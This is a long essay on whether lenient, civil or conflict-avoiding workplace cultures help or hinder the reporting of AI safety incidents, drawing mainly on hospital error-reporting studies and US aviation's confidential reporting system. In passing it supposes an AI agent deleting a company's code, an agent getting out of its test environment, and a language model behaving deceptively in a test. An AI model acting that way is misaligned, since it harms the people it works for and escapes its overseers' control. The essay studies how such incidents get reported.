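# Does a gentle workplace culture help or hinder the reporting of AI safety incidents?

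## What "gentle" can mean, and the steps from an event to a report

Incident reporting means recording events in which something went wrong, or nearly did, and passing the record to people who can learn from it or act on it. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals have long relied on it. At an AI company, the first people able to report an incident are usually the company's own staff. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that an AI model can pose risks while its developer is still training it, whereas an aircraft starts to endanger people when it flies. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often run models internally without internal safeguards. If a model does something alarming in that setting, an engineer or a tester sees it, and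 everyone else depends on that person to report it.

Whether people report an AI safety incident depends partly on how their colleagues and managers treat mistakes, bad news and criticism. It seems obvious that people speak more freely in a kind workplace, and almost as obvious that they also hold back remarks that would spoil a meeting. Researchers have measured reporting for decades, but in hospitals and aviation rather than at AI companies. The direct evidence from AI companies consists of a few incidents, some published documents and the accounts of people who worked there.

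### Incidents and near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an "incident" as any event that harmed someone or something in the real world, or could have. A near miss is an incident that could have done harm but didn't. A hazard is a condition in the system that could later lead to an incident. One of the paper's examples of harm is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. If the system had given the same command but lacked permission to delete anything, that would have been a near miss. Carelessly granting such permissions is a hazard, even if no incident follows.

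Wei and Heim add that there was no generally agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and they do not present theirs as ideal. A 2020 proposal, which Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote in their collection of early ideas on the subject, counts undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. That wording would arguably exclude a model that helps a fraudster exactly as its makers expected it might. Both definitions depend on harm, so they are awkward to apply inside an AI company when an agent gets out of its test environment but damages nothing. It is more useful there to call an event an incident if an AI system, or the way people handled it, caused harm or broke a safety boundary, and to keep "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not.

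The disagreement matters in practice because an engineer who sees something odd has to decide whether it counts as an incident. If the company has never said what counts, the easiest choice is to decide that it isn't one.

### Four habits that pass for gentleness

People call a workplace gentle for at least four reasons. One is *lenience*, which means not punishing people for honest mistakes. For example, a tester tells her manager that she accidentally left a safety filter off, and the manager changes the checklist but does not lower her appraisal. The closest commitment in AI companies' published safety documents is to let staff raise concerns safely, which does not amount to a promise to forgive the person who caused the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the documents of twelve developers, found that commitments on raising concerns varied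 widely and judged that those of Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, were arguably the strongest.

*Civility* is a respectful tone between colleagues. Suppose a researcher thinks a colleague's impressive safety score is worthless because the test questions leaked into the training data. She can tell the team so with a sneer, or she can say, "I think these questions leaked, can we check before this goes out?" Both versions are equally damaging to the result.

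*Conflict avoidance* means withholding or softening criticism or bad news to spare feelings or relationships. This is usually what people mean when they use "niceness" as a criticism. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, mention a small sign of it at Meta, where the chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News". They read the name as projecting a culture in which problems with products came second to revenue and growth. One room's name is weak evidence about communication across a very large company, and the motive they suggest is commercial, not a wish to spare feelings. Still, either motive may discourage a junior employee from reporting an awkward finding in much the same way.

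The remaining meaning is *low standards*, or asking little of people's work. At an AI company this need not mean short hours, since a team can work very hard on a model and still ask little of its safety checks. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made roughly this charge when he left in October 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. In *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), from the Texas radio station KLVI, a spokesperson replies that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. The station adds that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had also held back a model,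 GPT-6.1 Astra, for falling short of its safety standards, which is evidence that it has some. Trial and error works well for most software, so Robinson's complaint depends on the further claim that some errors with these models will be too damaging to learn from.

A manager can easily have one of these habits without the others. One can forgive every honest mistake and still repeatedly send back sloppy work. Another can be unfailingly polite and quietly end the career prospects of anyone who brings her a problem. So an outsider can learn very little about whether a company's staff report incidents from an employee's remark that it is "a gentle place".

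### Psychological safety and just culture

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without anyone holding it against them. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes six misconceptions about the term, including the idea that it means being nice. According to *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, a summary from Kerrissey's school, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people in a psychologically safe workplace believe that their colleagues expect them to share hard truths, and the debates that follow may be very uncomfortable. Leaders still turn ideas down, deal with mistakes and, if necessary, lay people off.

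On this account, a psychologically safe team does not avoid conflict or need low standards. This is partly a claim about what the term means. It does not show that teams told to be psychologically safe become frank rather than merely pleasant, and the existence of the article suggests that many have become merely pleasant.

Edmondson and Kerrissey also deny that psychological safety has to start with senior leaders, or that a rule can produce it. They doubt, for instance, that the workplace psychological safety act the Rhode Island state senate passed in 2024 could do so by itself. They say that teams build it "interaction by interaction" and that any team can start. Campos and colleagues say nearly the opposite about AI developers, that the tone at the top ultimately drives all aspects of culture. The two views may fit different kinds of report. A team leader can make it easy to say "my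 test was broken", but a report that ought to delay a launch goes to people the team leader does not control, so senior management's attitude probably matters more there.

In a *just culture*, staff know in advance that the organisation will not punish honest error but will punish reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. Campos and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a culture without retaliation against people who raise concerns. This looser definition leaves out the punishment of wrongdoing, and so also leaves out the main difficulty, which is telling honest cases from reckless ones. Managers at Mersey Care, an English health trust, have had to do this. A company that promised never to punish anything would avoid the task, but would also protect an engineer who deliberately switched off the monitoring to save time.

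The same difficulty affects the design of whole reporting systems. Wei and Heim compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States and observe that a system can aim to learn from events or to hold someone responsible for them, but that few systems do both successfully. People stop sending voluntary reports if the body that receives them can also fine the sender. Wei and Heim suggest that achieving both learning and accountability may require separate systems.

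### From an event to a report

A manager who wants to know how often things go wrong usually has only the *reporting rate*, the number of reports that staff file in a given period. That number is the end of a chain:

reports = events × chance noticed × chance judged reportable × chance sent

Someone must notice the event, think it is the kind of thing people report, and then send the report, knowing who will read it and what happened to the last person who sent one. The chance of passing each step applies only to events that passed the previous step. Two invented teams illustrate how these chances combine.

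| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events in the period | 100 | 60 |
| Chance noticed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance judged reportable | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance sent | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reports | about 11 | about 24 |

Members of Team A notice 80 of their 100 events and think 56 of those are worth reporting, but they send only about 11 reports. Members of Team B notice 48 of their 60 events, think about 34 are worth reporting, and send about 24 reports. Team B is much safer, but its report count makes it look more than twice as dangerous. Edmondson found this pattern in hospital wards, where better-led teams recorded more errors. Team B could match Team A's count by cutting its events from 60 to about 29 while its members stayed as willing to report, or, more quickly, by making them afraid to report.

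Suppose a third team has 100 events and notices them as often as Team A does. Its standards are slack, so its members judge only a fifth of the events they notice to be reportable, but they are willing to report those and do so with a probability of 0.7. That team also files about 11 reports. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell a frightened team from a careless one, though the two need different treatment.

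The four habits act at different points of the chain. Lenience should make people more likely to send a report, especially about their own mistakes. Civility may help at the same point, since a sarcastic reply is also a penalty. Conflict avoidance makes people less likely to send a report. It can also make them word a report so softly that the reader misses the point, an effect the formula leaves out. Low standards act earlier, because people who see the same anomaly every week stop regarding it as one. Kroll and colleagues call this "normalization of deviance", a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Low standards presumably also cause more events.

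The formula is crude. It gives every event the same chances, although a spectacular failure is harder to overlook than a slightly strange log file. It also treats the steps as separate, when they surely affect one another. For example, someone who expects trouble for reporting may stop looking closely. Finally, it ignores that several people often see the same event. If three witnesses each had a 0.2 chance of reporting it and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 0.49. But colleagues on one team don't decide independently, because they share a manager and remember what happened the last time someone reported something.

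In some fields, researchers can estimate what share of incidents is reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. For the three chances to multiply to 0.91, each must be at least 0.91. The high share probably owes something to the subject, because a bird in an engine is easy to notice and classify, and is seldom anybody's fault. Slightly deceptive behavior by a language model in a test is harder to notice and classify, and is more often somebody's fault.

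A report may still change nothing after it is sent. More reports are lost during *escalation*, when a concern is passed to someone with the authority to act on it. Campos and colleagues warn that people at each level of management have reasons to pass good news upwards, so senior managers may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. To use invented numbers again, if each of four levels passes on 70% of the bad news it gets, about a quarter reaches the top, or five or six of Team B's 24 reports. Even when the news arrives, the organisation may respond in the wrong way. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates, then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses from rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. Frances Haugen,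 a former Meta employee, testified that the company's internal researchers found Instagram was harming the mental health of teenage girls, and that the company systematically ignored the findings.

### Bringing safety culture into AI companies

Proposals to borrow practices from older industries go back several years. Stein-Perlman and colleagues gathered the early ones when they knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI lab. Their collection includes a 2023 survey by GovAI, a research organisation, in which 76% of 51 respondents strongly agreed, and another 20% somewhat agreed, that leading labs should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate government bodies and to each other. It also includes Shrishak's proposal for near-miss reporting modelled on aviation. The scheme would be voluntary and confidential, with a short form, and would offer those who use it limited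 immunity from fines, which is a legal form of lenience.

According to the collection, companies might not volunteer their incidents because a company that publishes them bears the embarrassment alone, while its competitors share the benefit of the lesson. Similarly, an engineer who reports an incident may bear the embarrassment alone, while her whole team learns from it.

Later work looked inside the company. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to cultivate a risk culture, meaning shared norms and attitudes about noticing and controlling risk. They also want a "speak-up culture" and a channel for anonymous reports. One reason they give is particular to AI, which is that staff may come across new dangers by chance while doing something else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear power. It found that researchers were studying the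 systems the nuclear and aviation industries use to investigate accidents and near misses, and it described this research as quite optimistic. Robinson's essay belongs to the same tradition. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his demand for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a company releases a frontier model.

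The companies have committed to little of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Even the higher scores rest on modest promises. Anthropic scored 50% for committing to regular compulsory training in information security, and xAI scored the same for saying it may survey its employees about important future developments in AI. These scores are for the companies' documents, and their actual behavior may be better or worse.

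The reporting habits of aviation and medicine may also be hard to transfer to AI companies. A pilot flies in the aircraft whose faults she reports, and a nurse knows the patient. An AI company employee who notices an odd test result will rarely meet anyone the model might harm, and the harm may be years away or never happen.

Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, favour much of what the importers propose, including teams in which people feel safe to speak and critics whose job is to think about the worst case. But, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn that engineers tend to treat culture as an operating system to be installed. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but somebody still has to act. For example, it may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on the airline having decided to accept a short-term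 loss to avoid a larger disaster. Likewise, they say, permission to raise a concern does not prevent the feared outcome. That depends on whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive or reopens the argument each time somebody raises it.

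## Hospital wards where better-led teams recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined researchers who were counting drug errors in hospitals. She studied whether well-run nursing teams made fewer errors, and expected that they would. Instead, teams whose members thought more highly of their manager and unit had more recorded errors.

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, begins with a medication error. A patient who had just had heart surgery should have been receiving heparin, which prevents blood clots, but an evening nurse found a bag of lidocaine hanging in its place. The patient had arrived on the unit more than 24 hours earlier. At least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care since the prescription, and several people had failed to notice the wrong bag. Edmondson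 considered this failure as critical as the original slip, and she asked whether some teams are better than others at catching mistakes before they do damage.

### Eight units in two hospitals

The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. Trained investigators counted the errors without any involvement from Edmondson. Every day for six months, they read patients' charts and talked to staff on the units. They also collected confidential written reports. They counted drug errors that had injured or could have injured a patient, so the totals included near misses. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. A 20-bed unit that is always full reaches 1,000 patient-days in 50 days, so it would record two or three errors in that time at the lowest rate and about 24 at the highest.

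Edmondson sent a questionnaire, adapted from one for airline cockpit crews, to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists on the units, and 159 of them (55%) replied. She then compared the units' average answers with their error rates. The measure she used, Spearman's rank correlation, depends only on the order of the units. One ranks the units on each quantity, takes the difference *d* between each unit's two ranks, and calculates

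ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *n* is the number of units. The result is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| What staff said about their unit | Correlation with the detected error rate |
| --- | --- |
| The nurse manager coaches staff well | 0.74 |
| The nurse manager sets a clear direction | 0.74 |
| The unit performs well | 0.76 |
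| Relationships in the unit are good | 0.74 |
| Staff are willing to report errors | 0.55 |
| Mistakes are not held against people | 0.44 |

The top four correlations met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, and the bottom two did not.

A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. Edmondson called that ranking "strikingly consistent" with the error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place. The nurse manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. On the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

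Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes the atmosphere on the units. In the punitive units, the nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes. One of their nurses trusted colleagues "not to make me feel worse than I do already". The magazine describes an almost linear relationship between openness and detected errors, but eight ranks are not enough to establish that.

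### Did the open teams make more errors or admit more?

Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. She had no count of true errors to test this against, but she had several indirect checks. She wrote that "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors" and thought it infeasible to separate them in most working organisations.

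The link between better leadership and more recorded errors got slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness. This is evidence against the explanation that good teams get the sickest patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more chances to make mistakes. Drug reactions that nobody could have prevented were unrelated to anything in the survey. If investigators had looked harder on better-led units, or if staff there had given more medicine, those units would probably have shown more of these reactions too.

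The most useful check, in a note to the paper, splits the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Among errors known only because staff volunteered them, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. Among errors that also turned up in the charts, it was 0.31. For direction setting, the figures were 0.76 and 0.41. A chart reviewer can find an error whether or not anyone reports it, so if open teams had really been more careless, the correlation should have been about as strong among the charted errors. This is good but limited evidence for Edmondson's reading, because nurses write much of what is in a chart, and an open team may also chart its mistakes more candidly.

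The main weakness is that there were only eight units. If two rankings of eight agree completely, moving one unit from the top of one list to the bottom lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.74 among eight units is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The four strong correlations are also not independent evidence, because the same people on the same units gave all the ratings, and someone who likes the manager will probably rate the unit's performance highly too.

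The two questions closest to Edmondson's explanation, on willingness to report and on whether mistakes are held against people, also gave the weakest correlations in the table, which is slightly awkward for her. Her data cannot distinguish teams that were more willing to report errors from teams that were better at noticing them. Units with better ratings also intercepted more errors before they reached a patient, so perhaps their members noticed more to report.

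Even so, it is much easier to believe that people hide errors from a manager who puts them on trial than that good coaching makes nurses careless. The study cannot show how large the effect is, or whether open teams make fewer errors in the end, an idea Edmondson called speculation. She also noted that, in practice, the teams most in need of improvement may be the least likely to reveal the errors they would have to learn from.

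The 1996 paper refers to a climate of openness or fear and never uses the phrase "psychological safety". Edmondson applied that phrase to teams in 1999, in a study outside health care. Kingston, Dowell and Mossburg (2022), in *Annual Perspective*, still use that study's definition for hospital staff.

### What staff say makes them report

Later researchers had far more data, mostly from a safety culture questionnaire that a US federal agency developed and hundreds of American hospitals use. The largest analysis covers 223,412 staff in 7,816 departments or units at 967 hospitals, who answered between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Burlison and colleagues, most of them at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, compared how closely ten aspects of safety culture were associated with reporting. According to St. Jude's *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report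 errors* (2016), the strongest association was with feedback, meaning that the hospital tells staff what it has learned or changed because of their reports. This held for errors caught before they reached the patient, errors with no apparent potential for harm, and errors that could have caused harm. Staff were also more likely to report if they thought the hospital would fix its systems and not blame individuals, but that association was weaker.

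Other analyses also link feedback to more frequent reporting, but find an even weaker link for lenience. Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015), in *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, used the same American survey and found that feedback about errors and organisational learning were most strongly associated with frequent reporting. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, a survey of Lebanese hospitals, used a regression to predict how often staff report events from several aspects of culture. The coefficient was 0.366 for feedback, 0.040 and not quite statistically significant for a nonpunitive response to error, and practically zero for teamwork within units. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City* found no significant correlation between nonpunitive responses and the frequency of reporting among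 nurses at a hospital complex in Jeddah.

None of these researchers counted reports, so their results are weak grounds for telling a hospital to worry less about punishment and simply respond to the reports it receives. On the questionnaire, staff estimate how likely people are to report a given kind of event, and the same staff rate the feedback. A nurse who is generally pleased with her hospital may give high marks to both. The Jeddah survey suggests that such answers can be far from what people do. Most of the nurses said that they report mistakes always or most of the time, yet 44% had filed no report in the previous 12 months. Some of them may have had nothing to report, but it is hard to believe that this was true of all 44%.

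Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a hospital can only give feedback on reports it receives. If nobody on a unit files a report, its staff will truthfully say they get no feedback.

Fear of punishment may also look unimportant because a regression can only detect the effect of something that varies. *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour* surveyed 256 emergency nurses in the Iranian city of Tabriz and found that only 19.7% of the answers about punishment for errors were favourable. If nearly everyone expects punishment, there are few nurses without that fear to compare the others with, and the survey would understate the effect of removing it.

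When researchers ask nurses directly why they do or don't report errors, the answers have a different emphasis. *Factors influencing the reporting of medication errors and near misses among nurses* (2024) is a systematic review of 42 studies published between December 1990 and December 2023. Its main finding, according to a summary by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership (*Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses*), is that nurses decide whether to report mainly by how they expect superiors, colleagues and patients to react. Nurses feared retaliation, and nursing students feared poor grades. The review describes underreporting as a particular problem among novices, who presumably know least about how their manager will react.

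Team-level surveys suggest the same. Munn, Lynn and Knafl (2023), in *A study of error reporting by nurses*, surveyed over 650 nurses and nurse managers and found that staff were more willing to report errors where leaders invited their views and the team was psychologically safe. In their statistical model, inclusive leadership was linked to reporting partly through psychological safety, as nurses whose manager asked for their opinions felt safer, and nurses who felt safer were more willing to report. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator of the Relationship Between Inclusive Leadership*, found much the same among 526 nurses in three South Korean hospitals. Both are single surveys of what people intend to do, so they show that these attitudes are associated, but not that one causes another.

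These findings conflict less than they seem to. Feedback is also a reaction to a report, and a nurse who files one and hears nothing concludes that she wasted twenty minutes. Fear may keep her from reporting her own serious mistake, while she may not bother to report the many small events that are nobody's fault in particular if she expects no answer.

### Why good units sometimes file fewer reports

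Researchers who count actual error reports often find fewer on the best units. Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, surveyed 1,033 nurses on 78 units in ten Catholic hospitals in the United States. They then counted the medication errors that each unit reported to its hospital's incident system over the next six months, an average of about 12 per unit. The survey covered two things that are easy to confuse. "Safety organizing" is a set of habits, such as discussing errors and questioning the usual way of doing things. Trust in the manager meant whether nurses thought the manager treated them fairly and acted with integrity.

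With other factors held constant, units one standard deviation above average in trust reported about 16% more errors (regression coefficient 0.20), while units one standard deviation above average in safety organizing reported about 11% fewer (−0.34). The result for trust agrees with Edmondson's, although the raw correlation between trust and reported errors was only 0.04.

Vogus and Sutcliffe put more weight on the combination of trust and safety habits, which had a strong negative coefficient of −0.68. This means that the link between trust and higher reporting weakened as safety habits grew stronger, not that trust reduces reports. Their coefficients imply that a unit with one standard deviation more trust reported nearly 40% more errors where safety habits were weak, but that trust made almost no difference where they were strong. Their graph does show high-trust units filing about one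 report fewer over the six months than low-trust units with equally strong habits. A plausible explanation is that poorly organised units have more errors for a trusted manager to hear about.

Vogus and Sutcliffe themselves doubt Edmondson's interpretation. They say most empirical studies link a good safety culture with fewer reported errors. They argue that if many reports were a sign of a safe unit, units with many reports should do well on other measures of safety, and they don't. Nurse managers rated quality lower in units that reported more errors. In earlier research, units with more safety organizing had fewer patient falls, and units with a better safety climate had fewer back injuries among nurses.

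Falls and injuries are hard to conceal, so the data on them are persuasive evidence that well-organised units are safer. But those data have little bearing on whether staff in these units report a larger or smaller share of the drug errors that still occur. The managers' ratings are weaker evidence, since a manager who reads many error reports may rate her unit lower because of them.

Vogus and Sutcliffe also acknowledge earlier work in which reporting systems captured only 5–15% of medication errors. At those rates, 12 reports could represent 80 to 240 errors. A unit that went from reporting 5% of its errors to reporting 15% would file three times as many reports for the same number of errors.

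A good climate can reduce the number of errors and raise the share that people report, so the number of reports goes up or down depending on which change is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better teamwork cuts a unit's errors from 100 to 70. If the share reported doubles from 10% to 20%, reports rise from 10 to 14. If the share rises only to 12%, reports fall from 10 to about 8, though the unit is equally safe in both cases. Edmondson asked mostly about the manager and relationships, which probably affect what people will admit. Safety organizing is mostly about how people do the work, which probably affects how many errors there are. That difference would account for much of the disagreement between the findings, though nobody has shown this by measuring true errors in the same units.

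Other studies of the work itself also tend to find fewer errors in supportive units. A study of 82 medical and surgical units in 14 New Jersey hospitals linked a supportive environment with fewer medication errors, according to *Supportive Nursing Environment Linked to Reduced Medication Errors* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors* (Chang and Mark, 2010) examined 279 nursing units and found a complex relationship between registered nurse staffing, learning climate and errors. An understaffed unit may make more mistakes and also have less time to record them, so researchers who leave out staffing can easily attribute its effects to the climate.

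People may also raise a problem without filing a report. In *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, Jung and colleagues (2023) surveyed 89 of the 127 staff in one radiation oncology department about psychological safety. Attending physicians felt safest, averaging 5.68 out of 7, and filed the fewest reports. The therapists, who deliver the radiation, felt least safe at 3.56 and filed 1.35 reports each in a year. The physicists and dosimetrists, who plan and check the doses, also had low scores and filed 1.78 each.

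In interviews, the physicians said they talked to someone directly. One took problems to the manager in private because the reporting system was too slow for serious problems. Others used the computer form to get around the hierarchy. "When we feel like our needs and frustrations aren't getting heard", said a nurse, "that's when we use" the system. A physicist joked that the therapists used it to vent.

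There are other possible reasons for the pattern. Physicists check treatment plans as part of their job, so they come across more errors. Jung and colleagues also had to leave out the anonymous reports, 74 of the department's 203 that year, and the people who felt least safe may well have written many of them. Still, the interviews show that a high count can come from people who have no other way to be heard. Something similar may explain why, in the 2026 survey *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah*, nurses who had reported more than 21 events thought worse of their workplace's safety culture than those who had reported none. A problem that a physician settles informally may get fixed sooner, but the next shift has no record to learn from.

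### Which kinds of gentleness the researchers measured

Most of this research is about lenience. Survey items on whether the hospital holds mistakes against people, or responds to them without punishment, measure it directly. The fairness that nurses in Vogus and Sutcliffe's study saw in their managers is related but broader, since a fair manager may still punish recklessness.

Civility appears only in passing. Good relationships within a unit, one of Edmondson's strong correlates, surely include some politeness, but also much else. The closest study of niceness is by Farag and colleagues, who asked 144 American nurses about warmth and belonging on their units, as well as leadership and trust. *The Influence of Nursing Leadership Styles on Medication Safety*, a 2026 review, summarises their results on leadership. Inspirational management had a direct effect that made nurses slightly less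 willing to report errors, and an indirect effect, through better feedback and less punishment, that made them more willing. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On this evidence, an inspirational manager did little for reporting unless she also answered reports and didn't punish the people who sent them.

Researchers have mostly studied teams with high standards. Edmondson's well-rated managers set a clear direction, and in the New Jersey study, a supportive environment included managers who listen to nurses' concerns and have high expectations of them. A head nurse has to insist that staff follow safety rules, and also has to welcome the news that someone has broken one. An international team led by Hannes Leroy studied this tension by surveying 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looking at their errors six months later, as Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves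 when leaders walk safety talk* describes. According to Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says*, nurses did not feel caught between following the rules and being honest about breaking them when their leaders practised what they preached. Strict rules can evidently coexist with lenient treatment of errors, at least when staff believe their manager.

None of these studies measured conflict avoidance. Lee and Dahinten came closest, since they asked nurses whether they withheld their views. But a nurse may keep quiet because she fears her manager or because she is fond of a colleague, and the two call for different remedies. A very friendly unit could score well on relationships, trust and freedom from punishment even if its staff kept each other's mistakes to themselves to avoid embarrassing anyone, and the questionnaires would not reveal this.

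### The SAFE Loop trial

Every study so far compares units or people as the researchers found them. A randomised trial could give stronger evidence, particularly if it counted errors separately from reports. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles has run one. Its registry entry, *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, describes it as apparently the first randomised trial of any intervention to improve incident reporting in health care.

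Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues (2023) describe the plan for a trial of a new reporting system in *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*. The trial covers 20 nursing units with about 1,980 nurses, with ten units randomly assigned to the new system and ten to the old one. Under the new system, nurses help choose one kind of medication error to focus on, learn to write more informative reports, and get reminders to report that error for a limited period. Investigators then look into the causes, and the nurses hear what they found and what the unit will do about it. Berdahl and colleagues designed the system for a hospital where staff filed more than 5,000 medication reports in 2021, most of them about near misses or errors that did no harm, but where too few reports were useful and acted on.

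The researchers also planned to sample the records of 1,520 hospital stays to find errors that nobody reported. Nurses would search the records, without knowing which group each unit was in, for signs of possible errors, such as a dangerously low blood sugar or a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Two physicians would then judge whether an error took place. If the new system works as intended, reports of the chosen error should rise while errors found in the records fall, a combination nobody could see in Edmondson's data.

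The trial will provide less evidence about gentleness, because no unit received a kinder manager or a promise of lenience. Units also receive the feedback together with training and reminders, so even a clear success would not isolate the effect of feedback. It is also somewhat unclear how to judge success. The published plan makes the rate of reporting one of two primary outcomes and the rate of errors a secondary one, but the registry entry reverses them. This could matter if only one of the two rates improves.

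So far there is only a pilot. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, tried the system on three units without a comparison group and found that it was workable and that nurses liked it. The *Journal of Patient Safety* published the pilot in March 2026. BiotechHunter, a site that tracks trials, lists completion dates of July 2024 for the main measurements and July 2025 for the whole study, but as of early December 2026 the team does not appear to have published the results.

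## Aviation schemes that protect the person who reports

A nurse who reports her own mistake usually has to trust her manager to be lenient, but pilots in the United States have a written promise of leniency from the government. The promise dates from the aftermath of a crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport because high crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. When they were 44 miles out, a controller cleared them for the approach without giving an altitude limit. The captain took this to mean that they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain in Virginia about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

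The captain remarked that the chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for part of the way, discussed it with the crew, and decided that the clearance allowed descent to 1,800 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) gives the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause of the accident. It traces that decision to unclear procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had known about the confusion for several years. Earlier the same day, another pilot who got a similar clearance had asked the controller for the minimum altitude and landed safely.

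About six weeks before the crash, a crew from a different airline had made nearly the same mistake. They also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, but they missed the mountain and realised their mistake after landing. They told their airline, which had started a reporting programme that January. Pilots could report without giving their names, and the airline promised not to punish anyone for what a report revealed.

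The airline followed up the report with the FAA's staff at the Dulles tower, and understood from them that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 nautical miles out and would watch the flights on radar if they had time. It also reviewed the approach with several of its other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending. The warning never reached TWA's pilots because, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for passing such details to other airlines.

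So lenience had worked in this case, and the failure was in escalating the report. The airline's reasoning was sensible given its evidence. If one crew misreads a chart that everyone else can read, the crew looks like the problem. Someone who collected reports from every airline would have had a better chance of seeing that the procedure itself misled crews. But in 1974 there would have been few reports to collect. Witnesses told the investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards for fear of punishment. They asked the FAA for a system that gave immunity to the person reporting.

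### How the American system works

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported his own error to the FAA would be confessing to an agency that could punish him. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which sets out the current rules, says the agency soon concluded that people would report more if NASA received and analysed the reports, since that would keep everyone involved anonymous. NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. It designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976 and which the FAA pays for.

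Anyone can file a report, including flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The reporter describes what happened on a form and gives a name and contact details in a separate section, the identification strip. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. NASA therefore tells people not to send it such reports.

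With any other report, the staff may use the strip to contact the reporter if something is unclear. They then stamp the strip with the time, send it back to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete anything in the report that could identify the reporter or anyone else it mentions. If the hazard is urgent, they quickly send the report, without names, to the FAA and others who can deal with it. The FAA says NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

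The returned strip leaves the proof of filing with the reporter alone. He may one day have to prove that he filed the report, but NASA should be unable to tell anyone who filed it.

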